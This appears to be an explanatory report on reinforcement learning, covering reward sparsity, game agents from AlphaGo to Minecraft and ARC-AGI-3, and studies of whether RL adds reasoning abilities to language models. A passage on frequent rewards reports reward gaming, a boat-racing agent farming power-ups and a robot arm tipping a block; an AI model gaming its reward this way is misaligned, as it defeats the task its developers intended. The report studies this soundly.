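This explanation works only if the model needs to change very little. There is good evidence that this is true for mathematics. Thinking Machines argued that if rewards supply so few bits, a small addition to a network should be able to store everything the model learns from RL. It trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. As predicted, training only 3 million added parameters worked as well as training the whole network.

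The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. RL on these numbers alone raised the Qwen model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for RL on the whole network. So a change of 208 bits gave about two thirds of the gain from training the whole network, and ten steps of R1-Zero's size could in principle supply about 25 times that many bits. Morris and colleagues conjecture that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as writing longer answers. The results may also partly reflect the choice of model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen models had seen similar problems in pretraining.

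*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from Bridgewater AIA Labs, a research group at an investment firm, extends the finding beyond mathematics. The group compressed the gains from RL on a 4-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes for programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as mathematics. But it first ran RL without a size limit and then transferred the result to a small update by grading every token. RL directly on the small update did worse because the reward was too sparse. A change can therefore fit in a few kilobytes and still be hard to find by trial and error.

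Learning from scratch requires a much larger change. A few thousand bits can select among behaviours, and perhaps among aims, that a model has already learned to imitate, but they can't specify a language. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each supplies about 3 × 10¹³ bits. Even if a capable agent needed only a ten-thousandth of that, supplying it through rewards would take 3 billion episodes, or more than 500 training runs the size of R1-Zero's. This assumes that the agent passes half its episodes throughout training, but a randomly initialised network almost never passes a difficult task.

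If RL can achieve a lot with few rewards because it starts from a good model, it should improve a better-pretrained model faster. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of various sizes on human games and then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding only complete solutions. Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's score by roughly the same amount, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

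Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For one small chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Pretraining was more useful at first, but RL became more useful once the model was good enough to learn from it. The relative value of the two kinds of training therefore isn't fixed, and a ratio of bits per token can't determine how to divide a budget.

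Ord also hypothesizes that the shortage of bits will limit how broadly a model improves more than how good it becomes at the tasks it trains on. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so it often produced abilities that surprised developers, and he expects fewer such surprises from RL. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing programs as evidence. They became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. However, those programs started without pretraining, so they are weak evidence about models that have already learned from human text.

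## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

Researchers have tested RL from scratch most thoroughly in games, because a computer can play them quickly and the score supplies a reward. For several games, they have also trained agents that began by imitating people, so we can compare the two approaches on the same task.

Reinforcement learning from scratch used to need a great deal of play, even in simple games. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, noted that one of the best methods of the time needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach human-level scores in a typical Atari game. Most people pick up such a game within minutes. By 2021, EfficientZero could reach that level in a typical game from a set of 26 after two hours of play. But the amount of play needed varies enormously between games, and for years reinforcement learning from scratch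 failed at some of them.

### Go

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how a network first learned to predict strong human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then improved through self-play.

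Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That comparison is unfair because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master is a closer match because it had the same design but started from human games. It lost 89 of 100 games to an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

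AlphaGo Zero received one reward per game, but it had far more than that to learn from. In each position, its network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the result. A search then explores 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities π(a). Once the game has ended with a result z of +1 or −1, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

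plus a small penalty on large weights. The sum is the penalty from next-token prediction, with the search in the place of the human author. AlphaGo Zero therefore imitates an expert at every move, and the expert is itself with more time to think.

The search requires the exact result of each move, which is easy to compute in Go because the rules fully determine it. At about 200 moves per game, those three days of play involved more than a trillion simulated continuations. Self-play also solves the problem of getting a first reward. Unlike an agent trying to open the silent combination lock, a beginner that plays a copy of itself wins about half its games, however badly it plays.

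Self-play leaves gaps in what a program learns. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play. The opponent won by steering KataGo into positions that self-play rarely produces.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with no opponent, gives the player no points until they climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. DQN, the DeepMind method that first learned many Atari games from the screen alone, scored 0. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 0 after 200 million frames for MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that plans better than DQN. An experienced human player scores 4,753.

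One remedy is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Exploration by random network distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the output of another network, whose random weights never change, on the screens the agent visited. The predictions become accurate for familiar screens but are poor for new ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. After about two billion frames, or roughly a year of play, an agent trained with the bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same RL method without it.

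Go-Explore did much better by using the simulator to return to places it had already reached. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) explain in *First return, then explore* that an agent may otherwise find a promising place, wander off and never get back to it. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, each with a saved state of the game. It picks a place, restores that state, tries random actions and adds any new places to the archive. Random search therefore only has to find the next short stretch of the route.

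This produces a fixed list of key presses, which fails as soon as the game varies slightly. A second stage therefore trained a network on the best routes while adding random variation. The network averaged more than 43,000 points without any specific knowledge of the game. The paper also presents a version that needs no saved states because it learns to walk back to a chosen place. This version also beat the average human score.

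A recording of human play can replace the search. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) started an agent near the end of one recorded game and moved the starting point earlier each time the agent matched the recording's score. A learner could solve the combination lock in the same reverse order. The agent reached 74,500 points, though the method still needed saved states.

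### StarCraft II

StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and build armies, does allow self-play. At each step a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions and sees only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. They then used RL to train it against a league of opponents that included past versions of itself and agents trained to find its weaknesses, which raised it above 99.8% of human players.

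The recordings also mattered after the first stage. A penalty kept AlphaStar close to the imitator throughout RL. In many training games, it also received extra reward for following a build order from a human game, so it kept practising strategies it might otherwise have dropped.

In a smaller experiment, the team removed the human data. The agent was roughly 800 Elo points weaker than the pure imitator, enough to lose about 99 games in 100 against it. This is probably because most good strategies work only after several minutes of coordinated building, and a beginner who carries out half of one loses to a cruder attack. When beginners play each other, one always wins, but it may learn little beyond crude attacks.

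Despite this failure, human recordings aren't necessary for every game of this kind. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team game of comparable complexity, without them and beat the world champions in 2019. By OpenAI's count, it had played about 45,000 years of game time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also reports that it received rewards for signs of progress such as gold and kills, and that hand-written scripts made some decisions, including which items to buy.

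### Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to chop wood, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used online videos to teach an agent to play Minecraft. Videos show what players see but not which keys they press, so the team recorded paid players for about 2,000 hours and trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. The second network could chop trees, but made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

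RL training then gave the agent a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent started as a model trained by imitation, with extra training on videos of early play. After 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, it found a diamond almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. People given 20 minutes found a diamond 15% of the time and made the pickaxe 12% of the time.

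The same RL training earned almost no reward when it started from a random network. To collect a single log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack key for 60 consecutive steps. A policy that presses the key with probability one half at each step succeeds with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. At three seconds per attempt, it would take about 100 billion years on average to collect one log.

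The starting policy also limited how far RL got in less extreme cases. When Baker and colleagues started from the general imitator, without the extra videos of early play, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron. They think the imitator was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials, which would be a failure of coverage. They also had to penalise the agent for drifting from the imitator. Without the penalty, the agent seems to have forgotten later skills while still practising the early ones, and it got no further than making crafting tables.

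A year later, DreamerV3 found diamonds from scratch. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow an action, and trains its policy on short imagined sequences inside that model. All ten of the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. (Scientific American (2025) gives nine days of continuous play for a first diamond. That seems to be the running time on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once.)

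DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier failure. Its agents didn't face the obstacle of making 60 consecutive key presses to break a block. They could also craft an item with a single action, whereas VPT's agent had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Both teams rewarded intermediate items, so neither showed that an agent can learn from a reward for diamonds alone.

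DreamerV3 started without human examples, but it did not learn mainly from reward either. Hafner and colleagues blocked its learning signals in turn on 14 tasks and found that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, a form of prediction, and less on predicting rewards.

Several newer agents have gone back to human recordings:

| Agent | Human play used | Own play in training | Reward | Controls | Episode length | Episodes with a diamond |
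|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL (2022) | 70,000 hours of video | about 200,000 hours | for each item | normal | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | none | about 1,400 hours | for 12 items | simplified | up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours with actions | none | for each subtask, from recordings | normal | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| Mirror with recorded actions (2026) | about 3,000 hours with actions | none | none | normal | 60 minutes | 5.5% |
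| Mirror without them (2026) | about 3,000 hours of video | 140 hours | none | normal | 60 minutes | none |

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent designed for settings such as robotics, where practice by a half-trained agent is slow or dangerous. Dreamer 4 learns a world model from recordings and does all its trial and error inside that model. In Minecraft, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, and trained to imitate the same recordings made one in 11%. In this comparison, learning to predict Minecraft helped more than a much larger amount of general pretraining.

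Mirror, introduced by Ryu, Chen and colleagues in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), starts with a video model that generates a few frames of what a skilled player would do next. A separate network, which starts from random weights, chooses actions to reproduce those frames. It then trains on the actions it took and what followed, whether or not the result matched the generated frames. If the agent reaches a step it has never managed, such as mining its first block, the video model keeps generating the same next frames until random variation produces the right action. Random search therefore has to find only one short step at a time.

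Mirror learned without rewards or recorded actions, and after 140 hours of play it crafted an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. DreamerV3 managed 1.7% after the same amount of play, although it had rewards and simpler controls. Mirror's episodes were longer, but Ryu and colleagues report that it keeps a large lead when episode lengths are equal. A hand-written rule set the video model's next target item, which gave Mirror some of the guidance a reward would otherwise provide. Ryu and colleagues attribute the lack of diamonds to the video model. When they replaced its frames with frames from an expert policy, the agent found diamonds after about 80 hours.

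RL is still useful for agents first trained on human data. *GROW* (2026) applied RL to a vision-language model and raised the best success rate on a set of Minecraft combat tasks from 39.2% to 49.0%, while cutting the average number of steps from 248 to 172.

### What made learning from scratch feasible

Every agent that succeeded from scratch could get an informative reward while still a beginner and could practice a great deal. AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five played opponents of their own strength. DreamerV3 was rewarded for reaching each of 12 milestones, the first of which was collecting a log. Go-Explore could restart from the furthest point it had reached. RL from scratch made almost no progress where a random policy needed a long run of correct actions before its first reward, as in VPT's version of Minecraft.

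The practice was feasible because simulators take few resources and run in parallel. A robot that needs a minute per attempt would take more than nine years to make 4.9 million attempts. Irpan argued that most real-world settings have the same limitation, and the newer methods only partly overcome it. Dreamer 4 needs no practice in the real environment, but it needs thousands of hours of recordings from people who can already do the task.

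Frequent rewards make learning easier, but they can also teach the wrong thing. In one of Irpan's examples, a boat-racing agent received points for collecting power-ups and went round collecting them instead of finishing the race. In another, a robot arm meant to lift a block was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over. Rewarding only the finished task avoids this problem, but that reward is often too rare to learn from. Self-play avoids both problems in Go, where winning is the whole task, but it can't teach a robot to fold laundry.

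These conditions are also largely forms of human help. Writing a list of 12 milestones puts part of the solution into the reward, and shortening the time needed to break a block removes a problem the agent would otherwise have to solve. An agent that learns "from scratch" has therefore often benefited from human knowledge.

### Games without instructions

The agents above practised each game before being tested on it. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests how quickly a system can work out a game it has never seen. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the test, launched it in March 2026 with games that come with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning.

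The score depends on how many actions a system uses. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains, if a person completes a level in h actions and the system needs a, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. Ten times as many actions as a person therefore earn 1%. Official runs stop at five times the typical human number, so a level that takes people 50 actions allows 250. The designers also checked that random play would not beat any level after the introductory one within a million steps. A randomly initialised network would almost certainly run out of actions before its first success. (A preview in 2025 was more generous to brute force, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).)

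When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, while people scored 100%. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. They were members of the public and, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, had one attempt at each game.

Some of these low scores had causes other than an inability to explore. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text. In this form, humans no longer needed fewer steps than the models, which suggests that the models had trouble with the visual and spatial format. The comparison is rough, because some of the puzzles can't be translated exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* argues against this explanation, because hand-built software around Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the format. But the same software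 left the score on another game at 0%, so it may have supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

Memory was another obstacle. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long histories. With the official setup, no leading model had gotten past the first level of that game.

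GPT-6 Astra did far better, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, and 99.9% on an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning.

The number of actions is more informative than the score. ARC Prize reports that on the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI by this measure. Astra recorded the positions of objects and the rules it had inferred in a compact notation of its own, and used these notes to plan several moves ahead. It did this within a single run, whereas DreamerV3 and the Atari agents learned each game through gradual changes to their weights. Astra needed very little experience,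 but its computing cost roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 to have a person attempt one.

A pretrained model can therefore explore far more efficiently than a randomly initialised network. Pretraining has already taught it some common features of games, for example that a shape that moves when a key is pressed is probably the player, and it can choose actions to test such guesses. In the lock comparison, it rules out most combinations before trying any.

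Pretraining alone doesn't seem to produce this skill. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the base models of early 2026 still did poorly even on the first ARC test, a 2019 set of much simpler puzzles, and that scores rose only when models learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, RL and alignment. A developer could also have trained a model on many similar games without seeing the unpublished ones. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them.

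The games also suit a learner that starts from human text. Their rules are fixed and never random. Their designers relied on ideas that people find natural, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, and kept only games that some newcomers could solve. Human expectations are a good guide to such games, but they may be much less useful in an unfamiliar branch of chemistry, where nobody chose the rules so that beginners could work them out.

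## Experiments on whether RL adds abilities to a language model

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) with RL directly on a pretrained base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The "Zero" in the name refers only to the skipped stage. A program rewarded correct final answers in a required format, and the model learned to write long solutions in which it tried several approaches and checked its results.

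The reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow the reasoning, which was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions before starting RL. It added these examples largely to improve readability, since RL had worked without them.

R1-Zero solved many more problems than its base model, but this doesn't show whether RL added new abilities. The base model may have been able to solve the same problems, only less often.

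### Counting attempts

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by giving each model many attempts at every problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. Here is an invented test with three problems:

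| Problem | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | 256 attempts, before RL | 256 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 0.01% | 99% | 2.5% |
| C | 0.001% | 5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Average | 4% | 32% | 67% | 68% |

RL made the model more reliable at problem A, which it could already solve. Problem C was practically out of reach before RL, and the model now solves it once in 20 attempts. The model could solve problem B before RL but now practically can't. Pass@256 hardly changes because the loss of B cancels the gain of C, so a flat or falling pass@256 doesn't prove that RL added nothing.

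The measure has other weaknesses. A model that fails on a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it, at 95% confidence. With a large k, a model can also succeed by guessing. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once.

### Base models catch up

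The best-known evidence that RL adds little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics, they compared the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion to RL-trained versions of the same models. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems that include images, but started from models that had already been trained to follow instructions. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

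The RL models did better when given a single attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the tests. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

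Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The programming results were similar, and a program is very unlikely to be correct by chance. A base model could also already check its own work, an ability that many people had credited to RL. In one solution, it calculated that a negative number of people owned all four items, wrote that there must be an error, and eventually reached the right answer.

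Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods only make a model more likely to produce reasoning that its base model could already produce. Their results support a weaker claim better. They trained the same base model with six RL algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem, all six resulting models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Clear losses appeared only with longer training. On problems held out from the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. The direct evidence that the base model could have written the RL model's solutions comes from comparing probabilities on only two problems.

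Some kinds of training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A Qwen model trained to imitate R1's solutions did better than its base model at every value of k. We would expect this if the difficulty lies in finding good solutions, because imitation supplies them.

### Gains and losses, problem by problem

ProRL (2025), a project at NVIDIA, tested whether longer RL training adds more abilities. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps, with measures to keep its answers varied, and reported that it learned to solve problems the starting model could not. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment did not test pretraining followed by RL alone. NVIDIA's later article, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, reported that progress eventually stalled and sometimes reversed.

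Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, then retested its models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. An earlier version kept a clear lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle, however many attempts both were allowed. On a graph-colouring task, by contrast, RL raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the starting model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

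Some of these gains and losses are due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 4,000 attempts on average will sometimes solve it within 4,096 attempts and sometimes fail. But luck alone should produce gains and losses about equally often, so it can't explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of a base model on the same problems, one with RL and one by imitation of worked solutions. With one attempt per question on Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% and the imitation model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts per question, the imitation model solved 66.9%, the original base model 63.2%, and the RL model 55.1%.

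In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose that the losses occur because RL reinforces whichever correct solutions the model happens to sample, which gradually concentrates probability on a few approaches. Rarer approaches, some of which would have solved other problems, disappear. This continues long after further training on a problem has stopped being useful. If a model gets one of eight training attempts right and its true success rate is 1 in 8, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of approaches.

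In their main experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. On two harder tests, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth epoch and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The team also tracked the problems the base model had failed 256 times. A noticeable share of them became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model later stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

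When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They then designed a method that gives these problems most of the weight. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the trained model scored within half a point of the base model. These results are good evidence that RL can raise pass@1 without reducing the range of problems a model can solve, but much weaker evidence that it can extend that range very far.

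### Building long solutions from short ones

RL might also make hard problems solvable by making a model more accurate at each step, much as practice on five-turn locks could help a learner open a 20-turn lock. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument for reasoning in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step solution 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If RL raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), even if it never practised the whole problem.

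One study tested whether RL on single operations alone lets a model solve chains of two to five operations. It used four algebraic systems with invented rules that the models couldn't have met in pretraining. After RL, models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families could solve chains that they had almost never solved before. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. RL raised the models' average performance but made them worse at some individual problems.

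The effect grows quickly with the length of the solution. With the same success rates per step, the success rate for a 20-step solution would rise from one in 29 billion attempts to about one in 1,250. Tests of problems with short solutions may therefore understate what RL can add, because a base model needs only a few hundred attempts to get five steps right by luck.

This calculation assumes that the model handles each step of a longer problem as well as it did in training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) describes a case where that assumption fails. The model received a short program and an output, and had to find two different inputs that produce that output. It could work backwards through the program or guess inputs and check them. After RL, it solved about 90% of problems with unfamiliar programs, and it worked backwards in 85% of its answers.

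On three harder variants, however, the model worked backwards less than half the time and often listed guesses until it ran out of space. On the least familiar variant, in which the input and output differ in length, only 6% of its answers were right. Pang and Wang then changed the training problems so that half had a single correct input. Such problems are less like the test but reward working backwards more clearly. After this change, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder variants, and its accuracy rose substantially.

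### Models whose pretraining is known

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the Qwen and Llama models were trained on, so it is hard to be sure that an ability is missing before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. A program could check every step of a solution, and they counted it as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

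In pretraining, the base model saw problems that took two to ten operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty. On problems with two to ten operations, RL on any of these ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which it almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the base model.

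This largely reconciles the earlier results. Competition mathematics is well represented in pretraining data, so a base model given enough attempts can already solve many of the problems that RL could teach it to solve.

A second experiment varied the base model's pretraining data. The same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one such setting, but only the simplest, with two operations, in another. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. RL failed in the second setting when its simple problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

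The base model therefore needed to learn only the basic elements of a setting, and RL could combine them with reasoning it had learned elsewhere. But 1% of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of training data on two-step problems. The experiment doesn't show whether a much larger model would need the same share of its corpus, the same number of tokens, or far fewer.

With a fixed amount of computation, dividing the training between the two methods also helped. Zhang and colleagues gave some models further next-token training on solutions with 11 to 14 operations before RL, which beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. A large share of next-token training was best for reliability on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a large share of RL was best for longer ones. Shen and colleagues found something similar in chess, where RL helped their models more if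 they had seen more human games.

### When every attempt fails

Typical RL methods for language models subtract the average reward from each answer's reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem therefore contributes nothing to training when every answer to it fails. With a success rate of 1%, all eight of eight attempts fail 92% of the time. With a success rate of 0.01%, they all fail more than 99.9% of the time.

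The simplest remedy is to train on easier problems first. Zhang and colleagues recommend problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves within several. They suggest retesting the model as it improves, because problems that were once too hard will become suitable for training. This approach only works if the harder problems share skills with the easier ones.

Trainers can also give the model part of the solution or a hint. *Reverse curriculum* methods start the model from a late point in a correct solution, much as Salimans and Chen started an agent near the end of a recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes RL on code-breaking puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which consistently earned higher rewards when it received hints. The hints were removed from one training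 run after 130 of its 251 steps, because a model may come to depend on them.

Cai and colleagues went further and gave the model a few complete solutions. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find the limit of its ability. They picked 20 problems close to that limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them and then ran ordinary RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain is large for so few examples, but the teacher contributed reasoning that the model hadn't found for itself, so the result doesn't show that RL alone can extend a model's ability past its limit.

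Process rewards are another remedy. Zhang and colleagues based 80% of the reward on the steps and 20% on the answer, and pass@1 on their longer problems rose by four to five points. But their program had the correct value of every intermediate quantity, which is rarely possible outside invented problems. They also trained on problems that the base model sometimes solved, so they didn't test how well process rewards work when the model never succeeds.

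A model can learn from failures alone if the method doesn't subtract the average reward. Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes that answer less likely and every other answer slightly more likely. This would be useless on the combination lock, because ruling out one of 10²⁰ combinations hardly changes the chance of finding the right one. It probably helped in mathematics because a language model's wrong answers mostly come from a few approaches, and once those become less likely, the next most likely approach is sometimes right.

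### Disagreements about facts and about the word "new"

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so it would write any solution given enough attempts. If an ability counts as new only when its probability was zero before RL, then RL can never add one. Everyone in this debate therefore limits the number of attempts, but they choose different limits.

Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the base model's success rate is below about 2.3%, which is roughly the upper limit that 128 failures in a row can establish. By this standard, solving the five-step problem whose success rate rises from 0.24% to 17% is a new ability. Yue and colleagues would not count it as new, because the base model would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in the 1,024 attempts they allowed on their hardest tests. The two teams could therefore agree on every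 measurement and still disagree about whether RL added an ability. Whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability also depends on the definition used.

They do disagree about some facts. Yue and colleagues found almost no problems that only the RL model could solve, whereas Chen and colleagues found a noticeable number, hidden in the overall scores by a larger number that the RL model could no longer solve. Differences in models, problems and length of training may explain this, and comparing results question by question on the same models could settle the disagreement. It is also unclear whether much longer RL on much larger models would keep adding abilities. ProRL's progress stalled, and Wu and colleagues found that some early gains disappeared with further training. But none of the models in these experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, and the companies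 with the strongest models don't release the base models that outsiders would need for a comparison.

In practice, the importance of the choice of limit depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. If a program can check a proof, a base model that finds it once in 1,000 attempts is slow but usable. A user who asks for legal advice can't pick the one good answer out of 1,000, and an agent can't unsend an email and try again. For such tasks, a model has the ability in any useful sense only if it is usually right on the first attempt, and the experiments consistently show that RL is very good at making models this reliable.

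## How frontier agents are trained in practice

The models in those experiments are small and open enough for outsiders to retrain. The companies that build the strongest agents publish much less, so any account of how those agents are trained has to combine technical reports, a few figures released for other reasons, and guesswork.

### What developers disclose

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of how a frontier model is trained. It describes a reasoning model that scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and other human writing, and tried to remove any text that an AI had written. Mid-training on a further 3.55 trillion tokens emphasised science, mathematics and code. Microsoft then ran RL for thousands of steps to produce three specialist models (one for scientific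 reasoning, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety). It combined these into a single model.

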